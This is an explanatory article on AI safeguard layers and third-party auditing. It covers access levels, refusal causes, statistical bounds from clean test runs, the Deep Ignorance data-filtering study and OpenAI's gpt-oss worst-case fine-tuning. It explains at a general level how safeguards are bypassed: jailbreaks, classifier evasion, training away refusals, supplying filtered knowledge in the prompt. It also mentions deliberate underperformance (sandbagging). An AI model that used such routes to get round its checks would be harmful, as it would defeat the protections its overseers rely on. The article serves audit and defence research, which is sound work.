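# Where an AI system's safeguards sit, and what outsiders can verify about them

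## Four places to put a safeguard and three kinds of access for checking it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text. Some of that text explains how to break into computer networks or grow dangerous microbes, and a model trained on it can give that information to anyone who asks. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical measures or processes that keep a system from causing harm. Customers, insurers and governments all have an interest in whether the safeguards work, but for the most part they have to rely on what the developer tells them.

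AI auditing is meant to replace the developer's word with evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of the most capable systems as rigorous third-party checks of developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. How far such a check can go depends on where the safeguard sits in the system and how much of the system the developer lets the auditor see.

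### One request, four layers

A safeguard can sit in the data a model learns from, in the model itself, in the software around the model, or in the rules on who may use it. Real services mix these four layers in different proportions, so suppose a service has all of them and a user asks it for a laboratory protocol to make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

The access rules apply before any text reaches the model. Under access gating, the developer limits the model, or only its more advanced biology abilities, to approved users such as vetted laboratories. The developer may also have banned the user for earlier misconduct. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, people who circumvent the company's safeguards can lose access to its systems.

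If the account passes, the request enters the serving system, the software that runs the model and connects it to users. There, a separate check called an inference-time classifier runs while the model is in use. It can examine requests, answers or the model's internal signals, and it can block a request or an answer. The serving system also holds the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation and that may include topics to avoid.

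Suppose the classifier misses the request, which then reaches the model. The model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine how it responds. After the main training, developers usually add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests that it may well be able to fulfil. But our imaginary user has worded the request cleverly, and the model starts to answer.

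The model's answer depends on what it learned. A developer can use pretraining data filtering to remove dangerous material from the text a model first learns from, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. If the filtering worked, the protocol will be vague or wrong. The answer then passes through the serving system again, where a classifier can block it before it reaches the user. The request therefore passes through the layers in roughly the reverse of the order in which the developer built them.

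Developers use several layers of safeguards because any one of them can fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment of the model, blocking safeguards and monitoring among its measures under the heading "defense in depth." Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards. The same risk gives outsiders a reason to ask which layer is preventing harm.

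A safety behavior is something a system reliably does, or declines to do, to prevent harm. It is in a layer if removing that layer stops the behavior. If the model answers once the classifier is switched off, the refusal was in the serving system. If getting an answer takes further training on harmful examples, the refusal was in the weights. For the access rules, removing the layer means logging in with an approved account. For the training data, it means restoring the texts the filter removed, either by training the model on them or by supplying them with the question.

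This test can mislead when two layers of a stacked system are each enough to block the same request. If an auditor switches off the classifier, the refusal persists because the weights also produce one, and if they retrain the weights but leave the classifier running, the classifier still blocks the request. Someone who removed only one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. To measure what one layer contributes, an auditor has to remove the others, which requires the developer's cooperation unless the weights are public.

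### The ambiguous refusal

An outsider normally has none of these switches. They send the virus request through the API, the interface other programs use to exchange text with the model, and get a polite refusal. The refusal alone may not show which safeguard produced it.

A refusal can have at least four causes, which look alike to the user but fail in different ways. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) points out that a refusal can come from the model's weights or from a dedicated classifier that triggers an automatic reply. An account restriction can produce much the same message, as can a lack of knowledge if the model's reply acknowledges it. A trained refusal can also hide a lack of knowledge, because users can't tell whether a model that refuses could have answered.

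| Cause of the refusal | Layer | How it fails | What remains if someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Training data | Someone supplies the missing knowledge, in the request, through a search tool or by further training | The gap in knowledge, until the thief fills it |
| Refusal training | Model weights | A jailbreak, meaning an input that gets the model to allow what it should block; or further training | The habit of refusing, until the thief trains it away |
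| Classifier | Serving system | A wording or encoding that the classifier does not recognize | Nothing, unless the thief chooses to run the classifier |
| Account restriction | Access rules | A stolen account, or one approved on false papers | Nothing |

These differences affect whether a developer can release a model, and in what form. Bowen and colleagues combine two findings: whether the model has dangerous capabilities with its safeguards off, and whether the finished product refuses dangerous requests. If the model lacks the capabilities and refuses, it is probably safe even as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. If it has the capabilities and refuses, it may be fit for release through a restricted API, but the developer should keep the weights away from outsiders and invest in protecting them from theft. Someone who sees only refusals cannot tell these two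 models apart. A model that complies with dangerous requests is easier to notice, but what the developer should do still depends on its capabilities. If it lacks dangerous capabilities, its weak refusals are mainly a warning about the next, more capable model. If it has them, the developer should not deploy it until the safeguards improve.

An outsider can get some evidence of whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or withholds it by asking for the same knowledge in two ways. Bowen and colleagues used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that probe hazardous knowledge but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. Two OpenAI models of the time, o1 and GPT-4o, both scored 70 to 75 percent on the chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous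 requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent, so ignorance cannot be the main reason o1 refused more. The models are long out of date, 39 requests is a small sample, and a quiz score is a poor measure of the ability to help make a weapon. The design is still good, but it cannot distinguish refusal training from a classifier, because both block the open requests without affecting the quiz.

To learn more, an auditor needs the developer's help. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer can offer an auditor who still only sends inputs and reads outputs: the option of switching classifiers off, a "helpful-only" version of the model that was never trained to refuse, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before its answer. With these, the auditor can remove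 the safeguards one at a time. The auditor starts from an approved account, which removes the access rules, then turns off the classifiers, clears the system prompt of restrictions, and swaps in the helpful-only version. If the model still does not produce the protocol, it probably lacks the knowledge, although the auditor may have asked badly, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

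A weakness of removing safeguards one at a time is that the auditor has to trust the developer's word that each one is off. Bowen and colleagues mention cybersecurity tests by Meta in which models "without guardrails" still refused requests, so some safeguard was evidently still there. A helpful-only version also doesn't always exist. Many developers train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they have to make a version without safeguards specially for the test. If that version is less capable than the real model, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the real model lacks the ability being tested.

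### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the standard terms for what an auditor can see. With black-box access, auditors design inputs and analyze the outputs. With white-box access, they have the whole model. They can inspect its weights, its activations (the internal signals that arise as it processes text) and its gradients (which show how a small change in any number would change the result), and they can fine-tune it (train it further). Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as a view of some activations or of the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The paper also describes a special case, "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

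They also define "outside-the-box" access, or documentation access, which covers training data, source code, methods, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues extend the list to system logs, board minutes, approval emails, records of computing use and interviews with staff.

Documentation access is a separate kind of access that an auditor does not automatically get with deeper access to the model. Casper and colleagues give it its own column in their comparison of techniques, and its entries are almost the opposite of those in the white-box column. An auditor with full white-box access can attack, dissect and retrain the model but needs documentation to examine the training data or the developer's methods. Documentation alone does not let the auditor query the model. This matters for the four layers because the weights do not include a list of the texts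 that a filter removed or a record of which customers the sales team approved.

Charnock and colleagues also separate access to the model from information about the model, and they add time as another dimension. They note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. More of one dimension does not seem to make up for a lack of another. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a secret trigger. It is very hard to find by black-box testing, even for someone who has the full training dataset and the document that sets out how the model should behave.

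Papers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access in different places. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues treat viewing the chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues treat it as grey-box. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training data in white-box access, though Casper and colleagues keep the two separate. A reader who sees only "grey-box" in an audit report therefore cannot tell whether the auditor could fine-tune the model. Auditors should state what access they had and which methods they used, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

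Their main argument, though, is that black-box access is not enough. A language model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss some jailbreaks and backdoors. Black-box auditors also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access allows stronger methods. Auditors can use gradients to compute a harmful input instead of searching for one, and researchers created several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models and then transferring them. Fine-tuning can bring out capabilities that refusal training has only hidden. Internal signals can also give some evidence that a problem is absent, while black-box tests can only show that one is present.

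*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box access, treating it as the minimum for any informative audit because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Black-box testing also works on any system, whatever is inside. Google went further while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input and output tests. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that it would always hold. But the point about faithfulness is sound, because an auditor who studied only the weights would know nothing of the classifier or the account rules and could badly misjudge what users get. Black-box testing is the right way to find out what a deployed system does today, but it is close to useless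 for finding out what would be left after someone removed a safeguard. Controlled experiments have since begun to measure how much the deeper kinds of access add.

Developers usually object on security grounds. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and probe its classifiers will learn how to get around them, and Charnock and colleagues note that even next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage comparable risks, and that auditors can work through a restricted interface, in a secure room on the developer's premises, or under the confidentiality duties that bind financial auditors. These arrangements seem workable but were largely untried as of January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model.

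### Presence, coverage, strength and durability

Suppose a developer announces that a classifier blocks requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor can ask the same four questions about this classifier as about any other safeguard.

Presence is whether the safeguard exists. A few blocked requests are reasonable evidence of a classifier, though not proof. A model's lack of information about a topic is weak evidence of a data filter, since the model might have been too small to learn the material anyway. The auditor would want to see the data or the filtering code.

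Coverage is whether the safeguard is active in what users get. The classifier might run in the chatbot but not in the API, or on the version the auditors tested but not on the one the company released a month later. To check coverage, an auditor needs to compare configurations, because a black-box test of one product does not carry over to another.

A safeguard's strength is how well it resists attack while it is in place. The most worrying result is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many harmful requests, because once one person finds it, thousands can use it.

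Durability is how much money, computing time and skill it takes to remove the safeguard altogether. Researchers measure it with removal studies, in which they try to remove a safeguard and record the effort. They often do this by tampering, which means changing the model's weights or activations, for example through further training. Only the developer, or someone the developer has given access, can run such a study on a closed model.

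A safeguard can be much stronger than it is durable, or the reverse, though people often conflate the two. A classifier may withstand months of expert attack, but someone who holds the weights can simply choose not to run it. A data filter may do little against a user who pastes the missing paper into the conversation, but putting the knowledge back into the weights requires finding the material and paying for the training.

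### What a clean run of tests proves

Black-box testing does have one thing in its favor that the other methods mostly lack, which is simple arithmetic. Suppose an auditor draws *n* harmful requests at random from a large pool, sends each one independently, and gets *n* refusals. Let *p* be the true failure rate, the chance that the system answers a request from that pool when it should refuse. The probability of a clean run is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, set that probability to 5 percent:

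(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 clean trials, the failure rate is below about 1 percent, and with 10,000 it is below about 0.03 percent. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a run this clean would occur at most one time in twenty. Even within the larger test's bound, a service that receives a million such requests could answer 300 of them, enough to do a good deal of harm. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million refusals in a row.

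The arithmetic holds only for random, independent draws from the auditor's chosen pool. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. Results from a pool of blunt requests in English don't support conclusions about subtle requests in another language. If the developer updates the system, the auditor has to start the count again.

Attackers break the assumption because they do not draw at random. If one wording in a million gets past all the safeguards, ten thousand random trials will miss it 99 percent of the time, and the auditor will correctly report a failure rate below 0.03 percent. An attacker who finds that wording will use it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker will be close to 100 percent. Attackers can also guide their search by learning from each refusal, building up to a request over several messages, or computing a promising input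 on an open model and trying it on the closed one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reflects this difference by evaluating challenging prompts separately from jailbreaks, including jailbreaks over several turns.

An attacker can succeed just by trying enough times. If the true failure rate equals the 3/*n* limit, an attacker who makes as many random attempts as the auditor did has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. This is one reason to combine layers, since an access rule that closes an account after a few suspicious requests prevents most of those attempts.

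Casper and colleagues state that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 3/*n* bound relies on one such assumption, random sampling. The bound also doesn't show which safeguard produced the refusals it counts. If an account restriction produced all 10,000, the auditor has measured that restriction and still doesn't know what the model would do for an approved user.

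## Deep Ignorance: filtering training data when everything is published

Pretraining data filtering is the only one of the four safeguards that tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether. Outsiders can hardly study it at the large companies, which keep their training data secret. So for *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained their own language models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the same data unfiltered, and released the models and the code. The team came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the University of Oxford. They posted the study in August 2025 and published the final version at the ICLR conference in 2026.

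### How the filter works

Deep Ignorance aimed to produce models that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons. Working with dangerous material would have limited what the team could publish, so they used a proxy, the virology and laboratory techniques that someone would need to know first but that are fairly harmless in themselves. An existing test of this proxy knowledge, WMDP-Bio, has roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Its makers also supplied 24,453 scientific papers that contain the proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

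The filter starts with a keyword search. The team used Llama 3.3, an open language model, to extract technical terms from the proxy papers, and kept those that were common there and rarer in general biology. The resulting blocklist has 6,178 entries, such as "filoviruses" and "viral evolution". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, go straight into the training data.

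On a set of labelled documents, the keyword blocklist flagged 98 percent of those with proxy knowledge, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A small language model, ModernBERT-Large, can therefore review the flagged documents. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a passage is to contain proxy knowledge. The filter discards a document if any passage scores above roughly 1 percent. A leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs may be kept after this review even if the blocklist flags it, while a paper on how to grow the pathogen should be discarded.

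The models trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion more with a higher share of science and of questions and answers. The "strong filter" uses only the blocklist in both phases. The "weak filter" does the same in the first phase but adds the ModernBERT review in the second, which keeps about half of the documents that the blocklist would have removed there. Every model has 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), the same architecture and the same number of training tokens, so differences in behavior should come from the data.

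Filtering added little to the computation needed to train one model. The weak filter added 0.61 percent. Running both stages on all the data added 0.83 percent, about half of which was used to generate examples to train the classifier.

### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice scores can mislead because a model can often guess the answer from the options. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest option scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of the test, in which they present each answer separately and record which one the model assigns the highest probability.

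| Training data | Documents removed, first / final phase | Multiple choice | Answers shown separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* study, both filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder version of the test. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter halved the unfiltered model's margin over chance, from 18 points to 9. A blog post about the study describes the best results as near random, which is accurate for the harder version but overstates the effect of filtering on the multiple-choice version.

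Filtering hardly changed general abilities. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. To check whether the filtered models were just unused to multiple-choice questions, the team gave an unfiltered and a filtered model about 99,000 practice documents in that format. Both gained about two points on the biothreat questions, and the gap between them stayed.

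The set-up probably makes the filter look somewhat more effective than it is. The team built the blocklist from the same collection of papers that the test's makers used to write their questions, so the filter was especially well suited to this test. The unfiltered model was also weak for its size. It scored 43 percent on the multiple-choice questions, against 65 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, so filtering had less knowledge to remove.

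### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Most safeguards that developers add after pretraining, including refusal training, leave the knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a more ambitious technique than refusal training. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal signals when it starts to process text on a forbidden topic.

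Filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally good as long as nobody changed the weights. Circuit breaking produced lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did on the harder version. Filtering also held up better against computed jailbreak prompts, while circuit breaking did better when the attacker put worked examples in the prompt.

When the team trained the models further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological weapons, the circuit-broken models' biothreat scores rose quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models so much virology, so the knowledge must already have been in their weights.

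The pattern was the same when the team fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related papers. They trained for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than any earlier tampering study they could find. The circuit-broken models returned to the level of the unprotected model after a small fraction of that training. The filtered models improved, but EleutherAI reports that they still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one at the end. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw a similar contrast with a different method of erasing knowledge after training. When they retrained the "erased" model on medical text, its error fell almost at once, while the error of filtered models fell gradually. Relearning speed is therefore a useful sign of whether knowledge is missing or only suppressed.

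Filtering is durable compared with the post-training methods, which it outlasted by more than a factor of ten, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the model's original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance safeguard would take less than $100 of computing time. Their estimate is for a run as long as the one O'Brien and colleagues tested, which did not quite close the gap. The shortfall hardly matters, because anyone who can run 10,000 steps can run a few thousand more.

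O'Brien and colleagues accept the point about computing but argue that the real obstacle is getting good data. The WMDP team spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect something comparable. The argument is plausible for secret or scattered knowledge but weaker for published science. EleutherAI therefore chose the word "tamper-resistance" over "tamper-robustness", and hopes that resistance will be enough against people who are short of data.

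In addition to filtering, the team tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the biothreat papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the training data. This brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and some scores on the biothreat tests even rose, perhaps because the false papers still familiarized the model with the subject and helped it guess.

### The open-book problem

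Filtering keeps a model from memorizing information, but the model can still use that information when it is supplied in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biothreat-related papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on the closed-book version and close to the unfiltered model on the open-book version.

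An attacker can therefore get around the filter by pasting in a paper or giving the model a search tool, without changing the weights. The experiment favored the attacker, because the abstract always contained the answer and nothing distracting. Real searches mix relevant and irrelevant text, although models have become good at sorting through it.

A model that can search, read hundreds of papers and work on a problem for hours may add a great deal to what a novice could do alone. A gap in its training data then matters little, because it can look up what is missing. The argument that a person who can find the relevant paper does not need the model was stronger when chatbots mostly answered single questions.

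Circuit breaking did protect against the open-book questions, because it interferes with processing the topic wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. But none withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying text on the topic, because the fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the text provided the information that filtering had kept out of the training data.

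The same weakness can be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. EleutherAI suggests training a model without the sensitive knowledge and connecting it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. The safeguard would then depend on the access rules as well as the training data, and an auditor would have to check both.

### What an outsider can check

The release includes 18 versions of the model with different filters and post-training safeguards, along with intermediate training snapshots for most of them. The code and the web corpus the team started from are public. The team withheld the filtered pretraining dataset as a precaution. Anyone who had it could compare it with the public corpus to find the documents the team thought most worth removing, which would be useful to both auditors and attackers.

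In this study, an auditor with only black-box access could have distinguished missing knowledge from knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking. The auditor would ask the closed-book questions, then repeat them with the source passage. The filtered models failed without the passage but did well with it, so they were not refusing and could follow the biology when it was in front of them. The circuit-broken models failed both ways. The test would be less reliable on a commercial service, where a classifier might block the passage or the model might underperform on purpose.

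With white-box access, the auditor can retrain the model and measure how quickly its performance improves. A jump in performance after training on unrelated text shows that the model already had the knowledge. If performance improves only slowly on relevant text, that suggests the knowledge was absent, although the auditor may have chosen poor data or a poor training method. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such results could also support the safety case for a closed model, as evidence that a capability is absent and not just hidden.

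Neither kind of test shows whether a model's ignorance comes from filtering or from the model being small or lightly trained. Deep Ignorance settles this by releasing an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, which anyone can download and compare with the filtered one. Commercial developers do not normally publish an unfiltered version, and without one, an auditor who finds that a model is ignorant can only guess why.

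Inspecting the filter is a separate task that requires documentation access. The auditor checks which documents the filter removed, which dangerous ones it missed, and whether the developer applied it to all the training data. This can expose gaps that a quiz would miss. The expert-labelled examples behind the Deep Ignorance filter, for instance, were scientific papers, so the team had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognize the same facts in other forms. The web corpus was in English, so the study provides little evidence of how well the filter would work in other languages.

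But a thorough filter does not guarantee that the model lacks the filtered knowledge. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents in the final phase as the weak one, yet the model trained with it scored slightly higher on the multiple-choice questions. Models can also learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. An auditor who has to choose between testing the model and checking the filter records should test the model, because what it can do matters more than what the developer meant to remove. The records are more useful for judging whether the model's ignorance extends beyond the test questions.

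A full check involves repeating the training. For one of these models, that took about 15,600 hours on H100 chips, Nvidia processors common in AI work. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues use, one training run would cost about $62,000, roughly a thousand times their estimate for a single tampering run. Few auditors will do this, but the published recipe makes it possible. Coverage is the easiest of the four questions here, since an auditor downloads the same file as every other user. It becomes harder once someone modifies the model and posts the altered copy.

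When the study first appeared, EleutherAI noted that some companies, including OpenAI, reported filtering training data for safety, but that none described their methods, how much data they removed or what effect the filtering had. Stella Biderman, who had the idea for the study, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive". EleutherAI attributes this secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

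### Larger models and other subjects

Other teams have found the same basic effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent relative to random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities.

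Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and training models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. Token filtering could remove the one clause about pathogens from a page on hydroponics and keep the rest. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7000 of the computation, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size.

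Their experiment also tested whether a model that knows nothing of a subject can still recognize what it should refuse, a reasonable worry about combining layers. After refusal training, models trained without the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusing ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The choice of filter can therefore affect how well the next layer works.

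Evidence is mixed on whether filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models could catch up with retraining equal to a smaller share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then measured the cost of restoring the lost performance. The share of training needed for recovery rose with model size. However, they trained all their models on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Even for the largest protein model, recovery cost no more than about $80. The trend might make tampering expensive for much larger models, but nobody has tested that.

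In the medical experiment in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), about 0.1 million tokens undid document filtering at every model size from 113 million to 1 billion parameters, whereas 305 million tokens were not quite enough in *Deep Ignorance*. A durability figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test and the attacker, and the two studies differed in both. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which a model can probably improve at by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi also tuned their attack separately for each model.

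To make the filtered knowledge harder to recover, *DETER* uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. At regular intervals during pretraining, it adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting those documents. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the amount of training text needed for recovery about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still only about twenty books' worth. It did little damage to general performance and somewhat more to performance in biology. The method also makes the model harder to audit, because the model has both missing and suppressed knowledge.

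Another option is to collect the dangerous knowledge in one removable part of the model, as in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Maiwald et al., 2026). A developer could then produce two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and one without the sensitive part for everyone else.

A harder problem is knowledge that a model can work out from harmless text. In the protein study, predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved from the smallest model to the largest, and the filtered models got about 36 percent of that improvement (margin of error 13 to 60 percent) without training on any viral proteins. Further training on non-viral data alone closed between a third and two thirds of the remaining gap, depending on the test. But for the more basic task of predicting missing pieces of a sequence, the models needed data from the viral family in question.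 Deep Ignorance provides little evidence about how much a model can work out this way, because its models were small and had no instruction training. A model that reasons well and knows ordinary biology might reconstruct a good part of what a filter removed, and a filter strict enough to prevent that would also remove much of the biology.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. When the prompt included harmful examples, the model scored 0.85 for compliance with harmful requests, compared with 0.67 for its unfiltered counterpart. Their explanation is that a recipe depends on precise information from a few documents, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no special knowledge.

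Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because finding flaws in programs draws on the same skills as writing and repairing them. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice tasks it uses later in training. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures, but it still did better than the previous Kimi model. Outsiders who have the weights can measure how well the model hacks, but to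 confirm the 9.5-point reduction they would also need the unfiltered version and the company's test.

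## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a filtering claim when the training data is secret

O'Brien and colleagues published nearly everything an outsider would need to check their filter, which large developers rarely do. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It said it had filtered their training data for safety, but it did not publish the data.

### What OpenAI claimed

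OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material from an earlier model, GPT-4o. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes the removed CBRN material as "certain harmful data".

The claim covers only pretraining and does not mention hacking. OpenAI gives no figures for how many documents it removed, how many dangerous ones the filter missed, or how much less the models know as a result. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) adds only that OpenAI filtered with "safety classifiers" and its Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text. OpenAI describes filtering there as an additional layer of defense and says that most of its effective safety work happens after pretraining.

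OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) mention in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. This is a blunter measure than a filter because it reduces the amount of biology data in general.

### The worst-case study

OpenAI's main public argument for releasing the weights rested on an attack it made on its own model. Wallace and colleagues reasoned that refusal rates are not very informative for an open-weight model, because an attacker can retrain it. So before the release, they tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

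They first used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for some of them, and rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles solved by exploiting a flaw to recover a hidden string.

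The comparison models were o3 and three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did as follows on the four main biology tests:

| Test | What it measures | Compared with human experts | Compared with the other open models |
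|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | Above | About the same |
| Tacit Knowledge | Facts that people usually learn only by working in the field | Below the experts' most common answers, but above most individual experts | About the same as the best |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | Below | Slightly better |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below | Clearly better |

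The model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. Training it to hack made little difference, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below High in both fields, and that releasing it would add only a little to what people could already do with open models.

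This was a serious test, with better training tools than most attackers have. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But as they acknowledge, small increases across a series of releases can still add up to a dangerous level. The comparison is also out of date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models now follow closed ones by about four months, so an attacker today can choose much stronger models than those in the study.

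The study provides much less evidence about the filter, because the attack did not try to undo it. OpenAI therefore has no published figure for how durable the filter is. Wallace and colleagues note that further pretraining, for example on the documents the CBRN filter removed, might make the model more dangerous than their method did. An attacker would not have the documents OpenAI discarded but could collect published papers on the same subjects.

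Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect of the reduced biology data. They trained o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose developers had not halved the biology datasets, not to refuse. It did about as well as gpt-oss on the biology tests. They suggest that an attacker may gain little from quickly adding biology data back. The result could equally mean that the reduction removed little of the knowledge these tests measure. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the CBRN filter, and the two models may differ in other ways.

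### What the outside reviewers saw

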